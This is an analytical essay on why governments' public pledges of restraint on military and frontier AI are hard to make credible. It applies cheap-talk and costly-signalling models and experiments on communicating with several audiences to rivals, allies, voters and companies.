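# How multiple audiences limit what states can credibly declare about restraint in military and frontier AI

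## What a state pledges when it declares restraint on AI, and who is listening

A government makes a declaration of restraint when it says publicly that it will limit, or not do, something it could do with artificial intelligence (AI). For example, it might promise that humans will always take part in major military decisions. Rival governments, allies, the government's own voters and legislators, and the companies that build the technology all hear this promise. Each is an audience, meaning a group that draws conclusions from what it hears and can act in ways the government cares about. Scholars of communication call the difficulty of choosing one message for listeners with different interests the multiple-audience problem. It matters for AI because words that calm one audience may alarm another, and a government that foresees this may say less than it means or say something that nobody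 believes.

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used nearly the same words as this example to describe an understanding between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026).

### What each audience wants to learn

A rival wants to know whether a state that declares restraint will really hold back. If human commanders must approve every large strike, the rival has less reason to fear a sudden machine-run attack, and perhaps less reason to automate its own forces. But it might equally conclude that the state will be slow to act. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, said that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A force with that aim would welcome an opponent's promise to wait for human approval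 because the delay would give it an advantage.

The rival will also consider what the declaring state does. On September 30, 2026, seven weeks before Trump and Xi met, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. Such a command can be consistent with a pledge about "major" decisions, depending on what "major" means, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that the two governments have yet to settle which operations qualify. A cautious planner on the other side would assume that any operation that doesn't qualify may still be automated.

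An ally that hears the same declaration asks whether the state making it will still defend the ally. Many allies rely on extended deterrence, a stronger state's promise to defend them that is meant to deter attacks. If a hostile neighbor's missiles could reach such an ally within minutes, a pause for human approval that looks prudent to the protector may look to the ally like a gap in its defense. The ally could respond by building its own weapons or by coming to terms with the neighbor, and the protector would probably dislike both.

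Voters and legislators want to know whether they are safe and whether their country is losing, and these concerns conflict. US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November 2026 that the top priority in Congress must be to "rein in frontier AI labs" and to ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. Trump told reporters the same month that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI). A voter who agrees with Ansari would find the pledge about military decisions far too small, while one who agrees with Trump may find it reckless. The pledge also affects legislators' own work. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment as the US military adopts AI, and neither has passed. A president's public promise might help such bills pass, or give reluctant colleagues a reason to think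 them unnecessary.

Companies want to know what the government will require of them. A firm that sells targeting software would use the pledge to predict contract terms, such as a requirement that a person approve the strike, a record of who approved it, and perhaps a test of whether that person understood what the software recommended. A firm that trains large general-purpose models would look in the same statement for hints of limits on what it may build or sell. Trump addressed that concern when he told Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" regulations but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", a remark Frudd also recorded.

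### Types, cheap talk and costly signals

All four audiences are trying to infer the speaker's type, a private fact about the state, which here is whether it really intends restraint. A government that has decided to keep a person in every launch decision is a different type from one that plans to hand those decisions to software as soon as the software is good enough, but both can make the same public statement.

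A state's declaration of restraint is cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. A minister's remark in a television interview that humans will stay in charge is cheap talk if no law, contract or budget follows from it. Whether listeners learn anything from a declaration depends on which other governments would have made it. Every government promises human control, for instance, because the promise requires no sacrifice and earns applause, so listeners cannot use it to tell restrained governments from unrestrained ones. This is called pooling. In separating, the two types of government reveal themselves by sending different messages, as when the restrained government invites inspectors and the unrestrained one refuses.

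A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Say that a rival starts out thinking there is a 40 percent chance that the speaker is restrained. A restrained speaker always makes the pledge, and an unrestrained one makes it with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the rival's belief after hearing the pledge is

P(restrained | pledge) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*q*).

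If unrestrained governments always make the pledge too (*q* = 1), the rival's belief that the government is restrained stays at 40 percent. If they make it half the time, the belief rises to about 57 percent. If they never make it, the rival can be certain. The wording of the pledge is the same in all three cases, so a restrained government that wants to be believed needs a message that an unrestrained one would rather not send. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), describe the same problem for tough states, which can suffer because they cannot separate themselves from weak ones that bluff. Here the problem falls on the sincerely restrained state, because any state can copy its promises.

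The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act or statement that a state without the claimed intention would lose too much by imitating. Opening a command center to foreign inspectors is an example. A state that does keep people in the loop loses some secrecy, but a state that does not would also expose its lie. The signal is credible because the dishonest state loses more. If both lost the same amount, an unrestrained government that badly wanted its rival to relax would accept inspections as readily as a restrained one.

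Words alone can still convey some information. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, finds that purely verbal threats can inform because they change how other states see the speaker's intentions. The speaker knows this is dangerous and takes the risk only when it is resolute enough. This reasoning fits threats better than promises of restraint. A threat may provoke the state that hears it, which gives the speaker a reason not to make it idly, whereas a promise of restraint mostly pleases the rival, so even an unrestrained government has every reason to make one. If the promise carries a similar danger, that danger more likely comes from another listener, such as an ally who starts to doubt the speaker or a legislature that starts asking for proof.

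Domestic listeners can also punish a leader who publicly breaks a commitment. The political harm to the leader is called an audience cost. For example, a president who promised human control might lose an election after news of a strike that no person approved. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, sets out three conditions for such costs. First, some domestic group must have the means and the incentive to coordinate against the leader. Second, that group must think it worse to back down after a threat than to concede without having made one. Third, foreigners must be able to see that the leader could be punished, or the risk will not persuade them.

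Weeks argues that audience costs do not require elections, because the elites of many authoritarian states can remove a leader, as the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. In her statistical tests on military disputes, democracies had no significant signaling advantage over most autocracies. The exceptions are regimes where one person controls the means of surveillance and punishment, certain monarchies, and unstable or newly democratic states, where outsiders cannot tell how much danger the leader is in. A Chinese pledge on AI could in principle carry an audience cost. The size of that cost would depend on how strongly foreign governments believe that China's senior officials could still act together against their leader.

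Weeks's second condition is the hardest to apply to promises of restraint. Her cases involve threats, which make a leader look weak if he drops them. But a leader who drops a promise of restraint does more than he said he would, and some voters may approve, especially those who feared the country was falling behind. The audience cost of abandoning restraint could therefore be small or even negative.

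In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two kinds of costly signals, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader who ties his hands incurs a cost only if he fails to follow through, typically the domestic audience cost just described. A leader who sinks costs incurs them at the start and cannot recover them whatever he does later. Fearon's example is mobilizing troops. The image of tied hands comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed in the 1950s, as Reiter recounts in *Introduction* (2025), that states gain credibility by making it impossible or too costly to renege. A president who stakes his reputation on human control of AI in a televised address ties his hands. One who spends heavily on refitting command systems so that no strike order can go out without an officer's key sinks a cost, and also ties his hands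 somewhat, since removing the keys would take time and money.

### Where the idea comes from

Robert Jervis's influential book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) divides the evidence that states give about themselves into signals and indices. Signals, such as diplomatic notes, take their meaning from convention, and a dishonest government can send them as easily as an honest one. Indices are words or acts, such as an overheard order to a weapons factory, that observers trust because they seem tied to what the state can do or wants to do. As Jervis warned, a government that learns which indices its rivals watch can try to stage them. A spoken pledge on AI is a signal in Jervis's terms, and a rival will search procurement, exercises and deployments for indices that support it.

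Social psychologists have studied the problem of addressing several listeners at once in everyday situations, such as a teenager talking to a friend while a parent sits in the room. John Fleming, John Darley, James Hilton and Brian Kojetin named the problem in the title of a 1990 article. In *Mixed Messages* (1991), Fleming and Darley tested how well people handle it. High-school students recorded videotapes in which they gave the location of a secret meeting or said which of two objects they preferred. Each set of tapes contained one truthful message, one misleading message, and two that sounded misleading but hid the truth for particular viewers. The other senders, the senders' friends and parents, and adult strangers then watched the tapes. The students used hand signals and teenage slang to get the hidden messages to the intended viewers, and the other viewers missed them.

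*When Social Worlds Collide* (Van Boven, Kruger and colleagues, 2000) found similar skill, but participants in both of its studies considerably overestimated how well they had done. In the first study, they played a studious nerd to one person and a fun-loving party animal to another, then largely kept up both images when they met the two together. In the second, they passed a secret word to one listener while hiding it from another. The task seems to get harder when it requires an outright lie. In *Maintaining Lies* (Charles Bond and colleagues, 2004), students described a teacher honestly to one peer, dishonestly to a second, and then to both together. In front of the pair, they became halting and evasive, and came across as deceptive.

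These findings may carry over only partly to governments. The teenagers succeeded because their friends knew a code that their parents didn't. A state's rivals employ translators and intelligence services to break such codes, and legislators can read what a foreign ministry publishes. Governments also face a harder task than the one the experiments measured. A friend who noticed the hand signal had no reason to doubt it, but an ally that notices a quiet hint that a pledge won't apply to its defense must still decide whether to believe the hint. The finding about overconfidence perhaps transfers best, since holding high office doesn't stop someone from assuming that each audience heard only the part meant for it.

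### Military AI and frontier AI

States pledge restraint on both military and frontier AI, but their role differs between the two. In military AI, meaning AI in weapons, targeting and command, the state is the user. It buys the systems from companies, writes the rules for their use and gives the orders. When it promises that an officer will approve every major strike, it is making a promise about its own conduct. A sincere government can largely keep that promise by instructing its own forces.

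Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies, especially in the United States, hold most of the frontier capability that states make promises about. Bessent reflected this when he told CNBC that the best American defense against Chinese models was "for our labs to continue at the frontier". To limit what these companies train or release, a government needs a statute, a license condition, a purchasing contract or their consent, and the companies can lobby, sue or stall. Some pledges cover both military and commercial AI. Xi's call to "ensure that AI remains under human control", in Xinhua's wording as carried by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), would cover a company's chatbot as well as an army's drones.

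A rival that hears a government's pledge about frontier AI has to judge both whether the government intends to keep it and whether it can make its companies comply. Those companies make the same judgment, and whether the pledge is kept depends partly on whether they decide to obey.

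## One public message to two listeners: the cheap-talk model

A rival has little reason to believe a private promise of restraint, since an unrestrained government would say the same. But the promise can become believable if someone else hears it too, even if the government does nothing more to back it up. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when a second listener makes a promise believable and when it makes the first listener doubt a promise they would have believed in private.

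### How the model works

The speaker is a government that is either restrained (type 1) or unrestrained (type 2). It makes a statement, and two listeners each choose between two actions. A rival can relax or arm. An ally can keep relying on the government to defend it or hedge, for instance by building its own weapons. A rival that knew the type would relax if the government were restrained and arm if it weren't. An ally that knew the type would hedge if the government were restrained, because such a government might act too late to save it, and would rely on an unrestrained one.

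The statement is cheap talk, and neither listener can verify it. Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation, so in their model the government has no reason to be honest now in order to be believed later.

They write *v*1 and *v*2 for the speaker's payoff when the first listener responds correctly to type 1 and type 2, and *w*1 and *w*2 for the same payoffs from the second listener. A mistaken response always gives the speaker zero, so a negative number means that the speaker would rather that listener got it wrong. The numbers in this table, like all the AI numbers below, are illustrative and don't describe any real government.

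| | Government is restrained | Government is unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| Rival relaxes | *v*1 = 3 | 0 |
| Rival arms | 0 | *v*2 = −2 |
| Ally hedges | *w*1 = −1 | 0 |
| Ally relies | 0 | *w*2 = 3 |

A restrained government's payoff is 3 higher if the rival relaxes than if it arms needlessly. An unrestrained government's payoff is 2 lower if the rival recognizes that it is unrestrained than if the rival believes its pledge. With the ally, the restrained government is the one tempted to mislead. It wants the ally to keep relying on it, and it loses 1 when the ally learns the truth and hedges. An unrestrained government gains 3 when the ally knows it can count on quick and forceful help.

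Suppose the government speaks only to the rival, and the rival believes it. A restrained government tells the truth, since that earns 3 and a lie earns 0. An unrestrained one lies, since the truth would earn −2 and the lie earns 0. Both types therefore pledge restraint, and the rival, who can work this out, ignores the pledge. Now suppose the government speaks only to the ally. An unrestrained government says it is unrestrained and gains 3, but a restrained one makes the same claim to avoid losing 1, so the ally learns nothing either.

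In public, the government makes one statement to both the rival and the ally. A restrained government that tells the truth gains 3 from the rival's response and loses 1 from the ally's, for a total of 2. If it lies, both listeners respond wrongly and it gets 0. An unrestrained government that tells the truth loses 2 from the rival's response and gains 3 from the ally's, for a total of 1. It would also get 0 by lying. Both types therefore prefer to tell the truth in public, so both listeners can believe the statement.

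The general conditions follow from the same reasoning. Honest talk is possible

- in private with the rival, if *v*1 ≥ 0 and *v*2 ≥ 0
- in private with the ally, if *w*1 ≥ 0 and *w*2 ≥ 0
- in public, if *v*1 + *w*1 ≥ 0 and *v*2 + *w*2 ≥ 0.

An unrestrained government can signal that it is unrestrained by declining to make the pledge, because the model needs only two messages that listeners can tell apart. The conditions show only where honest talk is possible, and pooling, the outcome in which listeners ignore the message, is always possible too. If listeners expect empty words, the government has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the listeners are right to ignore them.

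### The five cases

Farrell and Gibbons sort every combination of numbers into five cases, according to which listeners could believe the speaker in private and whether both could in public. The table gives an AI example of each. In two of the rows, the home public is a group of voters, and both types of government would rather be honest with them. A restrained government gains a little from their approval, while an unrestrained one needs their support for a large military program and would lose that support if they thought it was holding back.

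| Case | Rival (*v*1, *v*2) | Second listener (*w*1, *w*2) | Public sums | Who can believe it in private | Believable in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (3, 1) | Home public (1, 4) | (4, 5) | Both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (3, −2) | Home public (1, 4) | (4, 2) | Home public only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −2) | Ally (−1, 3) | (2, 1) | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | (3, 1) | Ally (−4, 3) | (−1, 4) | Rival only | No |
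| No communication | (3, −2) | Ally (−4, 3) | (−1, 1) | Neither | No |

The example above is a case of mutual discipline. The government wants to deceive the rival in one direction and the ally in the other. It can't do both with one public statement, so it does better by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that would like bond-rating agencies to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. Neither audience should trust what the firm tells it privately, but both may be able to trust a public statement.

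In one-sided discipline, a speaker who would be honest in private with only one of two listeners is honest with both in public. An unrestrained government would gain 2 by fooling the rival into thinking it was holding back, but it would lose 4 by telling its own voters the same thing. The rival can therefore believe a pledge of restraint that the voters also hear.

Subversion is the reverse. The rival in that row has *v*2 = 1, so an unrestrained government wants the rival to know what it is, perhaps because fear of its machines will deter an attack. Neither type has a reason to lie to this rival, and a private pledge would work. But when both audiences are listening, a restrained government would rather pass for unrestrained, because the ally's alarm at a restrained protector now lowers its payoff by 4, while the rival's relaxation raises it by only 3. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that summits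 work this way. They write that the pull of the audience at home might leave "only vacuous posturing" if every negotiating statement were public.

The last row shows how the ally's alarm changes the original example. When *w*1 falls from −1 to −4, the restrained government's public total drops from 2 to −1, and the government stops declaring. An unrestrained government is also silent, so the rival learns nothing from the silence and keeps its earlier belief.

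Discipline therefore works only if the ally matters neither too little nor too much. If both of the ally's original numbers are multiplied by a factor *k* that stands for its importance to the government, the public totals become 3 − *k* for the restrained type and 3*k* − 2 for the unrestrained type. Both are at least zero only if *k* lies between two-thirds and 3. Below that range, an unrestrained government will accept the loss with its ally to fool the rival. Above it, a restrained government won't risk upsetting the ally. A government with one minor ally and a government that depends on its allies for bases and chips could thus both fail to make a believable pledge, for opposite reasons.

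### When silence pays better

A government that could make a believable pledge may still prefer to say nothing. What it gains from silence depends on how the listeners act on their prior beliefs alone. Let π be the prior probability that the government is restrained, *x*1 the rival's gain from relaxing when the government is restrained, and *x*2 the rival's gain from arming when the government is not. Without further information, the rival relaxes if π*x*1 ≥ (1 − π)*x*2. The ally makes the same kind of calculation about hedging.

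With the mutual-discipline numbers and the 40 percent prior used earlier, a rival that gains at least one and a half times as much from rightly relaxing as from rightly arming will relax by default, perhaps because arming is ruinously expensive. An ally that cares equally about both mistakes will keep relying on the government. Both types of government then do better by staying silent than by making an honest declaration. A silent restrained government gets 3 from the relaxed rival and loses nothing with the ally, compared with 2 from an honest declaration. A silent unrestrained government gets 3 from the trusting ally and loses nothing with the rival, compared with 1.

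Farrell and Gibbons call such a situation incoherent, meaning that, given the same prior belief, one listener acts as if the speaker were type 1 and the other as if it were type 2. Their example is a boss who has two candidates for one promotion and wants both to stay with the firm. Each will stay as long as she thinks she has a fair chance, so the boss does best not to reveal who is likely to be promoted.

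Suppose instead that the rival is more suspicious, so that by default it arms while the ally relies. The restrained government then gets 0 from silence and 2 from a declaration. Farrell and Gibbons argue that its declaration can be believed even if nobody expected it to say anything meaningful. The government can point out that it gains if the listeners believe a true pledge and would lose if they believed a false one. An unrestrained government that made the same pledge would relax the rival but alarm the ally, and would get 0 instead of the 1 it gets by staying quiet. The model therefore predicts that governments will publicly declare restraint when their rivals are already arming against them, and stay silent when their rivals and allies are both comfortable.

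### Degrees of restraint

With only two types, speaking publicly can't prevent honest talk that was possible with each listener in private. If *v*1, *v*2, *w*1 and *w*2 are all at least zero, then so are the two sums. One listener's presence can prevent honest talk with the other only if the speaker already wanted to lie to one of them. This result seems too optimistic, since diplomats often complain that there are things they could tell either side alone but not both together.

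McLean's (2008) master's thesis at Central European University, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, shows that the result depends on there being only two types. With three, the speaker can reveal part of the truth by identifying one type plainly and being vague about the other two. The speaker may also be willing to tell each listener something different in private but be unable to tell them anything together, which McLean calls mutual subversion. Her example is an organizer seeking money from two sponsors with opposed politics. The organizer would gladly tell each sponsor about the project that sponsor likes best, but in front of both would give a description that reveals nothing.

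The case is relevant to AI because governments can also hold back to different degrees. Suppose a government is fully restrained, partly restrained or unrestrained. The rival's correct response is worth 2, 1 and −4 to these three types, respectively, and the ally's correct response is worth −4, 1 and 2.

When speaking privately to the rival, a fully restrained government reveals its type and gains 2. The other two types stay vague, so the rival prepares for partial restraint and the unrestrained government avoids the loss of 4 that revealing itself would bring. When speaking privately to the ally, the unrestrained government reveals its type and the other two stay vague. Each listener therefore learns something in private. If each type revealed itself publicly, its total payoff from both listeners would be −2 for the fully restrained government, 2 for the partly restrained one and −2 for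 the unrestrained one. A government at either extreme would lose more with one listener than it gained with the other, and it can get 0 by passing as partly restrained. All three types would therefore claim partial restraint in public, and the listeners would learn nothing from the claim.

The example also depends on two assumptions about what listeners do when they are unsure. Each listener treats a vague private statement as a sign of partial restraint, and the rival, if it knows only that the government is at one of the two extremes, prepares for the unrestrained one. A cautious military planner would probably do both.

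Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, go further and let the speaker's type take any value from 0 to 1. For AI, 0 could stand for full restraint and 1 for none. The speaker, here a government, would like each listener to prepare for the true level. But each listener prepares for the level it infers plus a fixed amount, its bias. A rival with a bias of 1/2 prepares for much less restraint than there is, which tempts the government to sound more restrained than it is. An ally with a bias of −1/2 acts as though the government were more restrained than it is, which tempts the government to sound less restrained.

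They prove that when the speaker cares equally about both listeners, public talk works as it would with a single listener whose bias is the average of the two. If every level is equally likely beforehand and losses grow with the square of the error, the speaker can convey information only to a listener whose bias is smaller than 1/4 in either direction. The rival and ally just described are both beyond that limit, so the government can convey nothing to either in private. But their average bias is zero, so it can reveal its exact level in public. If the ally instead had no bias, the average would be 1/4. Subversion would then occur, because the government could tell the ally everything in private but could tell the pair nothing in public.

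In cases between these examples, the scale shows that a pledge can be believable and still convey very little information, which a model with two types can't show. Suppose the ally has no bias and the rival has a bias of 0.3, for an average of 0.15. The government can then send two credible public messages, one for levels of restraint from 0 to 0.8 on the scale and one for levels from 0.8 to 1. The reassuring message is true, and the rival is right to believe it, but it covers every government except the most aggressive fifth. In this range of cases, the government prefers a public statement to private talks only if the rival's bias is below about 0.29.

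Goltsman and Pavlov conclude that, in general, a public statement suits an audience whose members disagree sharply with one another but are moderate on average. If the average listener is extreme, private talks are at least as good.

A speaker can also combine public and private talk. An earlier version of the paper, *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008), gives an example with one unbiased listener and one whose bias is exactly 1/4. The speaker first announces publicly whether the level is above or below about 0.73. If it is above, the speaker privately tells the unbiased listener the exact level. If it is below, the speaker says nothing more. The speaker's expected loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 from public talk alone and 0.146 from private talk alone.

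The gain comes from the silence after the low announcement. In AI terms, a government that publicly claims to be restrained gives up its candid conversation with the ally, which makes a false claim less tempting. The mechanism is neat but hard to imagine in a real alliance. An ally that has just heard its protector promise restraint will ask for a briefing the same day, and refusing one would do damage the model leaves out. The improvement over a public statement alone is also less than 5 percent.

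In another of their examples, both listeners have the same bias, and neither would believe anything said in a purely public or purely private conversation. The speaker can still convey some information by reserving private meetings with one of them for conditions that are extreme in either direction. The other listener sees that a meeting took place, but not what the speaker said. A summit between governments can likewise inform outsiders before anyone has read a statement.

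Goltsman and Pavlov also qualify the "no communication" row in the table above. Farrell and Gibbons consider only strategies in which a given type always sends the same message. If one type sometimes sends one message and sometimes another, a little information can get through in the two-type model, even where the table lists no communication.

### An experiment with students

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010), Battaglini and Makarov tested the two-type model on 48 Princeton students, in four sessions of 12. A computer tossed a coin and showed the result to one student, the sender, who sent the message "Heads" or "Tails" and was free to lie. In the first 18 rounds, a single receiver read the message and chose between two actions. In the next 20 rounds, two receivers read the same message and each chose separately. The computer reshuffled groups and roles after every round so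 that nobody could build a reputation. Students were paid according to the points they earned and received about $25 to $33 in total, including a $10 fee for turning up.

The economists built each of the five two-receiver games by joining two of the one-receiver games, so they could see how adding a listener changed behavior with everything else unchanged. In games where the theory allows honest talk, it predicts that senders always tell the truth and receivers always act on it. In the other games, it predicts that messages match the coin half the time and receivers follow them half the time. The results for the two-receiver games, in percent, were as follows.

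| Case | Predicted | Senders told the truth | Receiver 1 followed the message | Receiver 2 followed the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 100 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| One-sided discipline | 100 | 92 | 97 | 17 |
| Mutual discipline | 100 | 94 | 95 | 92 |
| Subversion | 50 | 80 | 22 | 69 |
| No communication | 50 | 56 | 55 | 70 |

Senders responded to the second receiver much as Farrell and Gibbons would expect. The change was clearest in mutual discipline, where senders told the truth 43 percent of the time in one single-receiver game and 63 percent in the other, but 94 percent of the time when they faced both receivers. In subversion, honesty fell from 97 percent with the friendly receiver alone to 80 percent with both, though the theory predicted a fall to 50 percent. Many people seem to dislike lying even when it pays, as earlier experiments with a single receiver had also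 found.

Receivers did less well. In one-sided discipline, the sender would lie to receiver 2 in private, but receiver 1's presence should make the message trustworthy. Senders did tell the truth 92 percent of the time, yet receiver 2 followed the message in only 17 percent of cases, down from 56 percent when alone with the sender. Battaglini and Makarov think these students looked at their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver. In the subversion game, receiver 1 made a different mistake and became far too suspicious. These students followed the message about one time in five, although doing so would have been right four times in five.

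The one-sided result matters most for AI pledges because receiver 2 is in the same position as the rival in the home-public example. The rival should reason that the government wouldn't deceive its own voters, but a rival that thinks like receiver 2 will notice only that the government would like to deceive it. The parallel isn't exact, because the sender in the experiment wanted to mislead receiver 2 whichever way the coin fell, whereas the restrained government in the AI example wants the rival to know the truth. Students were much more willing to believe a sender who had a reason to lie about only one side of the coin.

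That readiness also weakens the evidence for mutual discipline a little. The two receivers in that game had already followed the message 81 and 85 percent of the time when alone with the sender, far more often than they should have. The second receiver's trust rose only to 92 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The senders' behavior is better evidence for mutual discipline than the receivers' behavior.

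Receivers in the two-receiver games made fewer mistakes with practice over the 20 rounds. Mistakes fell fastest among receivers whose own relationship with the sender pointed to the wrong answer. Foreign ministries have more experience than undergraduates, but they don't get to play the same game 20 times in quick succession and see the right answer after each round.

### How well the assumptions fit governments

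The model adds up the speaker's gains from each listener as though the two responses were independent, but between states one response often affects the other. If the ally hedges by building missiles, the rival may stop relaxing because of the missiles, whatever it thinks of the pledge. If this reaction reduces a restrained government's payoff by *c*, its public total in the mutual-discipline example is 3 − 1 − *c*, and it will stop declaring if *c* is greater than 2. This can happen even if the ally is no more alarmed than before, as long as the rival notices what the ally does about its alarm.

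In *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, Li and Peeters report an experiment in which the sender played an established firm with a motive to understate demand to two possible competitors, whose decisions affected each other. The messages conveyed more truthful information than theory predicted, and the receivers learned from it. Yet the receivers' decisions about entering the market were no more efficient than they could have been without communication. A rival and an ally may likewise both learn the truth from a pledge but respond to each other in ways that leave no one better off.

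The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone's interests. The rival believes the pledge only because it knows that an unrestrained government would lose 3 if its ally hedged by mistake. Suppose the rival thinks the government is equally likely to care that much or not to care about the ally at all. An unrestrained government that doesn't care will make the pledge falsely, since nothing stops it from trying to fool the rival. So the rival should expect half of all unrestrained governments to pledge. By the formula in the previous section, the pledge raises its belief that the speaker is restrained from 40 percent to only 57 percent, rather than to certainty as in the model with known interests. A government can't easily fix this by insisting that it values its ally, because an unrestrained one would insist on the same thing. A costly signal, such as stationing troops on the ally's territory,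 might persuade the rival.

Some students in the Princeton experiment overlooked the other receiver even though they knew all the payoffs. A rival state must also estimate how the speaker's allies and voters will react, in countries it may understand poorly, and then work out how those reactions affect the speaker's incentive to lie.

Real declarations of restraint also have more than two listeners, and each additional listener can change the result. In the "no communication" row, the public totals were −1 and 1. If the home public from the earlier example also listens, its gains of 1 and 4 raise the totals to 0 and 5, and the restrained government is again just willing to declare. A hawkish legislature can have the opposite effect. If it lowers a restrained government's payoff by 3 and raises an unrestrained one's by 1, adding it to the mutual-discipline example changes the totals from 2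 and 1 to −1 and 2, and the pledge that worked when only the rival and the ally were listening now fails. McLean also describes a case in which the speaker is honest with one listener only if two others are present, such as a politician who flatters voters unless both foreign investors and the European Union are listening.

Goltsman and Pavlov's model extends in the same way to many listeners. The speaker behaves as if it faced one listener whose bias is a weighted average of all the listeners' biases, with weights that reflect how much the speaker cares about each. To judge a pledge, an outsider therefore has to know who the listeners are and how much weight the government gives, for example, a chip company relative to a treaty ally. Governments probably don't know their own weights precisely.

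Finally, a public statement disciplines the speaker only if both listeners understand it in the same way. The model assumes that a message means whatever the types that send it have in common, and that everyone can work this out. A promise about "major" military decisions is harder to interpret. Suppose the rival takes "major" to mean only nuclear launches and keeps arming, while the ally takes it to mean any large strike and hedges. In the mutual-discipline example, a restrained government then gains nothing from the rival and loses 1 with the ally, so it would have done better to stay silent. If the misreadings are reversed, the rival relaxes and the ally dismisses the pledge as a formality. An unrestrained government can then make the pledge, fool the rival and keep the ally, for a total of 3 instead of the 1 it gets from honesty. Every type would make such a pledge, so the rival would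 have no reason to believe it.

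## Costly signals when one audience rewards what another punishes

A government that opens its military data centers to foreign inspectors sends a costly signal of restraint, which can convince a rival if nobody else is watching. But allies, voters and companies see the inspectors too, and each may reward or punish the government for it. The rewards can lead an unrestrained government to send the same signal, and the punishment can deter a restrained one from sending it.

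### The net cost of a signal

Suppose the rival's belief is worth 5 to any government (*B* = 5). A restrained government would lose 2 in secrecy by allowing inspections. An unrestrained one would lose 7, because it would have to move or shut down the programs it wants to hide. If the rival is the only audience, inviting inspectors gives a restrained government a net gain of 3, while an unrestrained one would lose 2 overall. Only the restrained government invites them, so the rival can believe that a government that does so is restrained.

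Let *n* be the government's net gain from all the other audiences' reactions to the signal. Applause from voters raises *n*, and an ally that cuts back its cooperation lowers it. If *n* is the same for both types and the rival believes the signal, a restrained government gains 3 + *n* and an unrestrained one gains *n* − 2. These numbers are again illustrative.

| Net reward *n* | Restrained government gains | Unrestrained government gains | Who would send a believed signal |
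|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1 | −6 | Neither |
| −3 | 0 | −5 | Restrained only, and only just |
| 0 | 3 | −2 | Restrained only |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | Restrained only, and only just |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | Both |

The signal separates the two types only if *n* lies between −3 and 2. At *n* = 3, the insincere government also wants to signal. At *n* = −4, the sincere one stays silent. If *c*R and *c*U are the costs to a restrained and an unrestrained government, the general condition is

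*c*R − *B* ≤ *n* ≤ *c*U − *B*.

The cost minus the other audiences' reward must be at most *B* for the restrained government and at least *B* for the unrestrained one.

The width of this range is the difference between the two costs, here 5. Changing the value of the rival's belief, *B*, shifts the range without changing its width. At *B* = 7, the range runs from −5 to 0, so any applause would tempt the unrestrained government to make the gesture too. Popular gestures therefore deserve the most suspicion when they come from the governments that most want to calm a rival.

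The signal loses its meaning gradually as *n* rises above 2. Suppose the rival relaxes in proportion to its belief, so that a belief of 80 percent is worth 4 to the government instead of 5. At *n* = 3, an unrestrained government then breaks even by signaling when the rival's belief is 80 percent. With the 40 percent prior used earlier, the belief settles there when one in six unrestrained governments signals. At *n* = 4 it settles at 60 percent. At *n* = 5 every unrestrained government signals and the belief is back at 40 percent. When *n* falls below −3, the signal fails suddenly, because no restrained government will send it even if the rival would believe it completely.

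A government can respond by changing the size of the signal. If it doubles the inspections, and so doubles both costs, the range becomes −1 to 9, which includes the troublesome case of *n* = 3. If it halves them, the range becomes −4 to −1.5, and a restrained government facing *n* = −4 is again just willing to signal. A believable signal therefore has to cost more when it is popular with the other audiences and can cost less when it is unpopular, up to the point where their punishment outweighs everything the rival's belief is worth. This assumes that *n* stays the same when the signal changes, but a larger gesture would probably draw more applause and more alarm.

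The other audiences may treat the two types differently. For the signal to work, their reward to the restrained government must then be at least *c*R − *B*, and their reward to the unrestrained government at most *c*U − *B*. A legislature helps the signal work if it can inspect secret programs and applauds only a government that has really closed them. If both costs are zero, the unrestrained government must lose at least *B* with its other audiences, which is how discipline works in the cheap-talk model.

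### Firms that borrow in front of their competitors

Even within the range, a restrained government may prefer that no government signal. At *n* = −2, it gains 1 by proving its restraint. If every government stayed silent, the rival would still see a 40 percent chance that the government is restrained, and the government would gain 2 if the rival relaxed in proportion to that belief.

The earliest formal treatment of a signal whose value to one audience depends on another appears to come from corporate finance. In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) study a firm that knows its own prospects and needs to raise money. Both investors and a second party, such as a competitor, see the financing contract. What the competitor concludes from it affects how it competes, and therefore the profits from which the firm will repay its investors.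 Gertner and colleagues circulated a working paper version in 1987, two years before Farrell and Gibbons published their cheap-talk model.

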